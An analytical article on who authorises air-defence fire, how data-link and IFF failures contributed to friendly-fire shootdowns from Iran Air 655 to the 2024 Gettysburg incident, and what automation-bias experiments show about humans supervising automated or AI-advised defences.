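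Little of this applies to regional ballistic missiles. Because there is so little time to respond, the Joint Chiefs recommend preplanned responses that units have tested and rehearsed. But the type of missile alone does not determine whether authority is delegated. For the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which protects the United States against long-range missiles, the authority to fire originates with the president. A warhead that coasts through space for 20 minutes or more leaves time for a high-level decision, though perhaps not for much discussion.

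Unit commanders can act in self-defence without waiting for authorisation from above. Under the standing rules of engagement issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they always retain the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. But an air-defence battery's job is usually to defend something else. The rule clearly covers a missile diving at the battery's own radar, but it is less clear whether it covers one heading for a runway 15 km away. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count the defence of other American forces in the vicinity as self-defence, while the U.S. Air Force cautions that self-defence may or may not extend to others, depending on the orders in force. A crew without clear orders could lose several seconds deciding whether the rule applies.

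After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley reports, the Air Force withdrew all engagement authority from Patriot units, even in self-defence. They could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force controller, which Hawley considers impractical against many ballistic missiles because there is too little time. Hawley says the change "took Patriot out of the fight", though by luck there were no more missiles to shoot at. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. This arrangement strongly protects friendly pilots, but it makes Patriot's defence against missiles depend on how quickly the controller can answer.

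### When the link fails

A broken data link can change who may fire, because batteries receive both permission to fire and orders not to fire over it. A battery under centralised control can then fire only in self-defence, so it may let through targets it would have been cleared to engage. A battery under decentralised control can keep firing, but its superiors can no longer stop it from engaging the wrong target.

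A battery that loses all contact also loses other units' tracks and IFF replies, so its commander has to decide alone with worse information. An aircraft that answered another unit's interrogator may now appear not to have replied. If headquarters opens a safe corridor for returning jets ten minutes after the failure, the battery will not know, and a jet in that corridor may look like an intruder. An order that sets weapons free until three o'clock is safer in this respect than one without an end time, because the commander can tell when it has lapsed.

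A partial failure is harder to plan for. If the data link is down but the radio still works, headquarters can give permission by voice, as in the Israeli Patriot case. The two sides then have to check they mean the same object by reading out its position, height and course instead of referring to a shared track. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s moves 5 km in 20 seconds, so a position that old is wrong by 5 km.

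## Why have defenders shot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

Defenders usually shoot down a friendly aircraft because of several faults, rather than a broken link or an outdated position alone. In the cases that investigators have reconstructed in detail, the faults occurred within a few minutes of each other, and the person who could have stopped the shot was busy with something else or working from false information. Sometimes the computer's output was wrong and the crew accepted it, but in the best-documented case the output was correct.

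### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military aircraft. The cruiser shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the *Vincennes* crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

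The ship's Aegis system detected the airliner just after take-off and tracked it accurately. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The airliner's transponder answered with a civilian code throughout the flight. The sailor in charge of identification had to move his IFF interrogator manually to follow an aircraft, but he left it aimed at the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions. The sailor read a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced a possible F-14. Another crew member then put "F-14" on the large screen used by the captain, William Rogers.

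Rogers first heard of the threat three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He told the task force commander that he meant to engage at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander told him to warn it first, but had no live data link to check the identification. One officer said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. At 20 miles Rogers held fire because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the supposed fighter.

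Once the aircraft was within 15 miles, one sailor repeatedly called out that it was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking it on the console in front of him. Rogers was watching the gunboats on the large screens, which could not show altitude. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment across the room.

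| | Ship's recordings | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Civilian code only | Also a military code used by F-14s |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3 to 4 miles from its centre line | Leaving the airway to attack |

Rogers gave the order to fire when the aircraft was about 10 miles away. His waiting had given the crew roughly an extra minute and a half, but they used it to repeat warnings and reports instead of checking the aircraft's altitude. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source of information.

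It is still unclear why the sailor reported a descent. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested that the sailor, under stress and already convinced that he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have confused the aircraft's falling distance with its altitude. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history for the U.S. Navy, attributes the error to a change of track number. *Vincennes* first called the airliner 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131. The computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. Cox writes that when Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got correctly described the American jet instead of the airliner.

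Fogarty's timeline partly supports this. At least one operator called up 4474 after the change and saw an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later gave for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a different mistake from the one Cox describes, in which two aircraft shared the number 4131. The system dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator called it up, apparently before the reports of a descent inside 15 miles, so the number can explain only part of the confusion. *The Vicennes incident* also examines how much the swap could have contributed.

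Senior officers disagreed on how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal and censured the officer who passed it on. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the censure withdrawn. He argued that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe may have been right, but that default label left the airliner's crew to show that they weren't hostile when they probably didn't know anyone was questioning them. The pilot was busy with air traffic control and, in Fogarty's view, probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency on which the ship was calling.

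The crew's experience also made an attack seem likely. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. Ships challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these challenges were a poor guide to what an unknown aircraft was likely to be.

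David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, correctly judged the aircraft harmless, although his ship had less capable equipment than *Vincennes*. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight, but the officer they said they had told did not remember being told. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that *Vincennes* had better information and did not pass on his assessment.

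Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, an IFF interrogator that follows the selected track, and training that includes airliners. He proposed no change to the rules of engagement. He also wanted radio warnings to quote the aircraft's transponder code, so that pilots could tell whom the ship was addressing. Crist rejected this wording because he considered another revised warning adequate. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

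### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

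The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives several causes for the shootdown. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending jet could fit them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF transponder had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not indicate. The battery could send encrypted interrogations but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though if the transponder had no power, it probably would not have answered in the simpler mode either.

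The battery was also without its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. FlightGlobal reports less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. These times may be measured from different moments. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous to anyone who believed the missile symbol. FlightGlobal puts the engagement at a range of 25 km, which a missile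 flying at 700 m/s would cover in about 36 seconds.

U.S. Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board did not dispute this, but it listed the rules among the causes.

After this loss, commanders kept launchers on standby as a precaution, which led to the second shootdown. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready without intending to fire, but the first available one fired automatically. The missile, a PAC-3, used its own seeker near the end of its flight. Hawley believes it searched for the non-existent missile and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

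The decision to fire concerned a different object, so nobody had mistaken the F/A-18 for an enemy. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Better IFF might not have helped, since the crew had no reason to interrogate the jet. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair and influenced by hindsight. The findings came out more than 20 months after the shootdown, when *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the authorities had decided against disciplinary action.

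The problems behind the two mistakes went back years. Hawley found that Patriot had sometimes misclassified tracks in earlier tests, but that little of this reached the crews' training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and asked why nobody had properly fixed it.

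The Army changed the software and the training, and tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters so that firing decisions would no longer depend on two people in a van. In the first large test of the new software, which Hawley observed in 2006, simulated friendly-fire incidents, lost tracks and broken network connections were still far too frequent. By 2017 instructors were teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before. DOT&E reports that a later software version, which entered operational testing in September 2016, was again meant to reduce false tracks and improve IFF.

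### Ukraine International 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for American retaliation, but Tehran's main airport stayed open. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guard crew operating a Tor, a Russian short-range missile system, shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the airport, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

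Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board later reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its north alignment was off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, he decided it was a threat and fired without the permission the rules required. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

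By this account, the radar had detected a real aircraft and measured its position relative to the launcher. The error came from the launcher's orientation, so watching the track for longer would not have revealed it. A call to the coordination centre might have revealed it, because somebody there could have compared the track with the list of departures. In 2021, a Canadian government team, set up because many of the victims had ties to Canada, accepted that the shootdown was probably not premeditated. It criticised Iran for blaming a few low-ranking personnel without explaining why the airspace was open or how the unit's supervisors had missed the misalignment.

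### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the U.S. Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The carrier group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Shortly before two in the morning, an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets was approaching the carrier to land. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile and fired at it.

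The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025. The two aviators in the downed jet watched the missile change course towards them and ejected before it hit. A minute behind them, the crew of another F/A-18F saw the explosion and then a second missile turning towards their jet. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Calls to cease fire had gone unheard or ignored.

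Several sources of information had failed that night. The cruiser's IFF had frequent intermittent faults, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working, so an aircraft that didn't reply to it looked much more suspicious than it should have. Link 16, the data link on which friendly aircraft report their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

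*Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had taken no part in planning the attack on Yemen. The crew was therefore among the least familiar with the group's flights, even though it was responsible for distinguishing returning jets from incoming missiles.

The investigators found that the *Gettysburg* captain's decision to shoot was "neither responsible nor prudent". He had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators judged him by all the information available to him, whereas Fogarty called Rogers's decision prudent based on the information Rogers used and believed. Rogers would probably have fared worse if judged by all the available information, since consoles around him showed the correct altitude, and the *Gettysburg*'s captain might have had a better defence under Fogarty's standard.

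The Navy replaced the captain about a month later but has not published any individual penalties. It also found that other ships had the same problem integrating IFF with Aegis. Officers told The War Zone that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident and had started 15 training initiatives.

### Shots from fighters, 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three U.S. Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six aviators suggested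 a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind.

Both versions may be consistent, because fighters are part of a country's air defences. No inquiry appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is still uncertain who fired and what that person saw. Early official accounts can also be badly wrong. In 1988, Crowe first told reporters that the Iranian airliner was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty contradicted all three statements, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

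On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. Its pilot ejected and is in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. On the present account, no ground-based or shipboard defence fired, so the loss is not evidence against automation in those systems. It isn't evidence in favour of automation either, because nothing is yet public about what the other aircraft's sensors showed or how its crew, if it had one, decided.

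### Where the mistakes came from

| Pattern | Case | What went wrong | Who released the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right, people misread it | Iran Air 655 | The crew reported a climbing airliner as a descending fighter | The captain |
| Machine wrong, people accepted it | Tornado, 2003 | The computer classified a jet as a missile | The battery crew |
| Machine wrong, people accepted it | F/A-18, 2003 | The system produced a track for a missile that did not exist | The tactical director, without meaning to |
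| Machine misled by its setup | Ukraine International 752 | A misaligned launcher showed the aircraft in the wrong place | The operator, without permission |
| Machine short of information, people misjudged | *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Failing IFF and data links hid the jets' identity | The captain |
| Ground-based machine probably little involved | Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Probably a fighter pilot |

The categories are rough. The *Vincennes* crew got their false F-14 reading from a device they had to aim by hand, so its design was partly to blame. In the Tornado case, people had chosen the criteria the computer applied.

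In most of these cases a person could have prevented the shot, but requiring someone to approve it would not have been enough. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed evidence independent of the computer's classification. Rogers needed someone to read a number off a screen, and the tactical director needed to know what his order would do. In Iran, the operator would have prevented the shot by obeying the existing rule, which required him to hold fire if he got no answer.

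More automation might have helped on the *Vincennes*, depending on the rule for firing. If the ship had been set to fire automatically at any unidentified aircraft that was inbound, within 10 miles and not answering by radio, it would still have shot down the airliner. If the rule had also required the aircraft to be descending, the ship would not have fired, since Aegis recorded the airliner climbing steadily. But under that rule, the ship would also have failed to fire at a real attacker that was climbing or flying level.

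Several of the aircraft shot down were flying as an attacker would. The Tornado and the F/A-18F were descending towards the defended forces, as aircraft returning to base have to, and the Iranian airliner's normal route took it towards the *Vincennes*. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors as extra protection alongside better IFF.

### The shots that nobody investigates

These cases show how defences can fail, but not how often. Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what the shootdowns are compared with. American units carried out 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were friendly fire. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board points out that the 60 or so Patriot fire units in the area may have observed friendly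 aircraft millions of times. If so, even a very rare error could produce a shootdown.

The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, friendly fire would have made up about 2 per cent of its engagements, even though the system would have been no better at recognising aircraft. With only nine missiles to engage, Patriot would have had to make fewer than one such mistake per 87,000 sorties to keep friendly fire below 5 per cent of engagements.

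The cases also cannot show whether human approval makes defences safer. A person had some part in every shot that investigators have explained, but people have some part in nearly all engagements. Suppose people approve 95 of every 100 shots and their approval makes no difference to the error rate. About 95 per cent of wrongful shots would then have human approval, and a list of them would seem to show that people caused the errors. To compare defences with and without human approval, researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft each spared in similar conditions.

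Hardly anyone records correct decisions to hold fire. When an operator waits on a doubtful track and it proves to be a friendly jet, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry. Hawley mentions "close calls" with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, but only as anecdotes. The *Gettysburg*'s near miss is well documented largely because the same ship had just destroyed another jet. Cox writes that the day before *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the cruiser *Halsey* warned two Iranian aircraft by radio and they turned away. That may have been a correct decision to hold fire, but it is recorded only as background to the *Vincennes* shootdown.

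A list of friendly-fire cases also leaves out the opposite error, which is failing to fire at a real attacker. In 1987, Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark*, which had not fired in its defence. The Navy then made clear to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attack before firing, and Fogarty listed the memory of the *Stark* among the influences on Rogers a year later. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire. In both cases, commanders reacted to the error they had just seen, without an estimate of how often the opposite error was likely to happen.

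Exercises can supply some of the missing numbers because the organisers know what every aircraft is and can count both the friendly aircraft that a crew spared and those it would have shot down. But the results also depend on how skilled the crew is. Hawley warned that the crews in the 2006 Patriot test had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, which made it hard to tell how much of the poor performance was due to the new software.

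## How well can people supervise an automated defence?

Even a skilled crew can miss a mistake after hours with nothing to do. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then commanding general at Fort Bliss, home of the U.S. Army's air-defence school, asked how to keep Patriot crews vigilant in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who took part in the Army Research Laboratory's response, thinks that people's attention drifts during the boredom and that one minute is too short to work out what the computer has been doing.

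### The quiet watch

Psychologists have studied the boredom of monitoring since the Second World War, when British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes they should have seen. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

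An air-defence computer can sound an alarm when a new track appears, so its operators have an easier job than Mackworth's volunteers. But no alarm sounds when the computer has mislabelled a track. To catch that mistake, operators have to keep checking output that is nearly always right. Suppose the computer mislabels one track in 1,000 and a proper check takes 10 seconds. An operator who checks everything will spend almost three hours for every mistake found. Understandably, people start to skip checks, particularly if their commanders have told them to trust the system.

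Automation also weakens the skills that people need when it fails. Hawley writes that operators who no longer do a task themselves are slower to notice something abnormal and to take over, and that over the years they lose basic proficiency. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an example from aviation. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The pilots stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Automation normally prevented stalls, so pilots had little practice in recovering from them. The cockpit also produced so many warnings at once that the crew struggled to see what was wrong.

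Simulators can restore some of this practice, but Hawley cautions that people most need to step in during extreme situations, which are the hardest to simulate. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

### Following a machine that is wrong

People also accept a machine's mistakes when they are busy and wide awake. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who ran the best-known experiments, divided these errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not give a warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite evidence against it.

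*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight task. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at points along a route. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events over about 67 minutes, the aid was correct on 88, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

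| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other published averages from the total.)

Students with the aid did better overall. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the events on which the aid failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless an error on one of those events did nearly twice as much harm as an error on an ordinary one. In air defence, such an error may do far more harm than that if the aid's wrong instruction is to fire at an airliner.

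The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overconfidence in it doesn't seem to explain their errors. They thought its instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed almost two thirds of the wrong ones. Those who said afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The students also had to press every button themselves, which in weapons terminology put them "in the loop". They still carried out most of the wrong instructions, so requiring approval does not by itself make people check.

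The participants were students in a cubicle, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The aid also failed on 12 events in about an hour, probably far more often than a crew would see in service. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots of airline-type "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays, made such errors too. Some of the pilots later remembered seeing confirming evidence that had never been there. Fogarty's medical advisers suspected something similar of the sailor on the *Vincennes* who reported a climbing airliner as descending.

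### Friend or enemy, with advice from an AI

Experiments on military identification have had more mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to examine the wings and tail, parts of which were hidden. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

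The people who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent for those with middling knowledge and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but relatively few participants scored near the top of the scale, and the rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

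Cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, did better at the task than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. These estimates allow for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

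Military education may explain the gap, but so might the fact that the civilians came from nine countries, had taken the survey three years earlier and had not chosen a military career. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate in the experiment than the other one, so the cadets were responding to a label, although Kahn and colleagues regard their response as well-judged trust. An operator who reads "95 per cent confident" beside a track is also relying largely on a label.

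Both groups also reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a serious problem for a defence short of time. This figure is probably too high because it appears to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

Military personnel in other samples have tended to ignore the machine. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) gives the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real targeting aid. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the advice reduced their distrust.

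In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those an AI recognition program might put beside a camera or a rifle, and a few of the labels were false. Neither the correct nor the false labels made a detectable difference, and the cadets seemed to rely on their own judgement of what they saw.

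According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, how much people depend on an aid varies with its reliability, the difficulty of the task, how well they can see what the aid is doing, and whether it only diagnoses or also recommends an action. These differences may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. The Australian cadets could look at the man and see what he was holding. Skitka's students had accurate gauges but had to take their attention off the joystick task to read them. A Patriot crew has less to go on than either group, because the picture on its screen is the computer's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could not see the jet directly. The Australian result is therefore probably a poor guide to air defence, even though its participants were future officers.

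### Simulators and busy operators

Most trials in more realistic settings have not measured how well people catch a machine's mistakes. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model adviser in a simulation of a guarded site. Participants sent a drone, a patrol boat, guards and emergency vehicles to deal with threats and false alarms. The quiet version had five incidents in ten minutes, one after another, while the busy version had 14, which could overlap.

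The adviser made credible suggestions, but participants did not respond faster or deal with the threats better. They used it fairly little and found it distracting when they were busy, which is when they might have needed it. There were only ten participants, all employees of the simulation company CAE and none with military experience, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The adviser used OpenAI models from 2024 and took up to about 10 seconds to suggest a next step. Current models are much more capable, but an operator still has to stop watching the tracks to read their advice, and has hardly any time to do so with only seven seconds to act against a supersonic missile.

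The U.S. Air Force has tested decision aids with serving personnel in a series of trials called DASH. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that, in the second trial, software produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it. The extra options are useful only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad. AFCEA, a defence communications association, describes a DASH trial in which battle managers worked through a scenario without the software and then through similar ones with it. Practice could account for some of any improvement in such a trial.

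### What Hawley concluded from Patriot

Hawley has studied Patriot and its crews for over 35 years, which gives him more direct experience of the problem than any of these experimenters. His main conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The crew may have to approve each shot, but if its members can't tell a bad recommendation from a good one, their approval delays the shot by a few seconds without adding any judgement. He complains that officials count a system as under "positive human control" when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console.

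After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut individual and crew training and staffed Patriot with less experienced people. Training aimed to certify crews for duty, and the Army's own inquiry later criticised it for "rote drills". A crew can pass a drill by pressing the right buttons in the right order, without having to decide whether the track on the screen makes sense. Hawley calls such crews brittle in the same way as the software, because both cope badly with cases they have not learned. Under Army personnel rules, operators also move to other jobs before they become really proficient.

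Better training might not be enough. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a system that nearly runs itself. He considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. Such systems aren't good enough to run unsupervised, and people are poor at watching for the moment when they need to intervene.

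This is one expert's judgement, made without a comparison group, but an earlier prediction supports it. Hawley set out the dangers in a 1992 working paper, and 12 years later a senior member of the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley himself is more modest, saying that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many. His evidence is therefore a good reason to expect such errors, but it can't show how far another six months of training would reduce them.

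Hawley does not want to abolish automatic fire. He thinks operators who trust the system too little could do harm by holding it back against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Montgomery has the same worry about operators at sea. Navy crews train in peacetime to put human judgement ahead of the machine, and might have to reverse that habit within seconds if a war began.

### Does the Army trust the machine more than the Navy?

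If training and habits matter this much, two services with similar machines should get different results. In their CSET report, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which have closely matching manual and automatic functions.

The US Army and Navy used automation differently in Patriot and Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and a 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army tended to rely on the machine while the Navy tended to rely on human judgement, and that organisations can build automation bias into their procedures or train against it.

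The contrast is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate doctrine as the cause, because the two services differed in many other ways. Patriot's small crew worked in a van, looking for ballistic missiles over a crowded battlefield. *Vincennes* had a large team with its captain present, and was in the middle of a gunfight. The shootdowns were 15 years apart and involved different software and enemies. With only one system from each service to compare, any of these differences could explain the outcome as well as doctrine does.

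The comparison also has no clear outcome to explain, since both services shot down aircraft they should have spared. The report has no count of the aircraft each service correctly left alone, so it can't show which approach led to fewer mistakes.

*Vincennes* is also an imperfect example of people overruling a machine. According to the CSET report, Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The ship's recorded data supported that, but an operator had labelled the track as an assumed enemy. The human-centred doctrine taught sailors to distrust the machine, but the 1991 manual also required them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and there was no correct IFF reply. A sailor who followed these instructions could still recommend firing on an airliner.

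A better test would give equally trained crews the same system and the same simulated attacks, with half the crews ordered to rely on automatic mode and half ordered to approve each shot. The organisers would count wrongful shots and missed attackers in both groups. The Army and Navy already have simulators for this kind of test, though they might not publish the results.

### What seems to help

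**Training** has some experimental support, though its effect depends on what people learn. In Skitka's second experiment, an automated aid gave 144 students six wrong instructions each. Students told only that they *could* check the aid followed an average of 3.8. Telling students that they *must* check it made no reliable difference (3.3), but explaining how automation misleads people cut the average to 2.6. That is a worthwhile gain from a short briefing, but these students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The explanation did not reduce omission errors. The experiment also didn't show how long the benefit lasts, which matters for a crew that may need the training months later.

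Hawley wants much longer training built around difficult cases, in which crews learn from experience when to trust the system. The West Point results are consistent with this, but nobody seems to have published a trial comparing Patriot crews who received the longer training with crews who did not.

**Rehearsing failures** by planting false tracks in exercises should keep crews checking the system's output, if a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera is right. The review, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Choosing how many false tracks to plant is difficult. If one track in four is false during training and one in 1,000 in war, crews may learn to hesitate over good information. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for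 Rapid Relevant Responses?*, also recommend regular practice with critical events, as well as tasks that keep operators alert on a quiet watch. They work for a human-factors contractor and offer no trial data.

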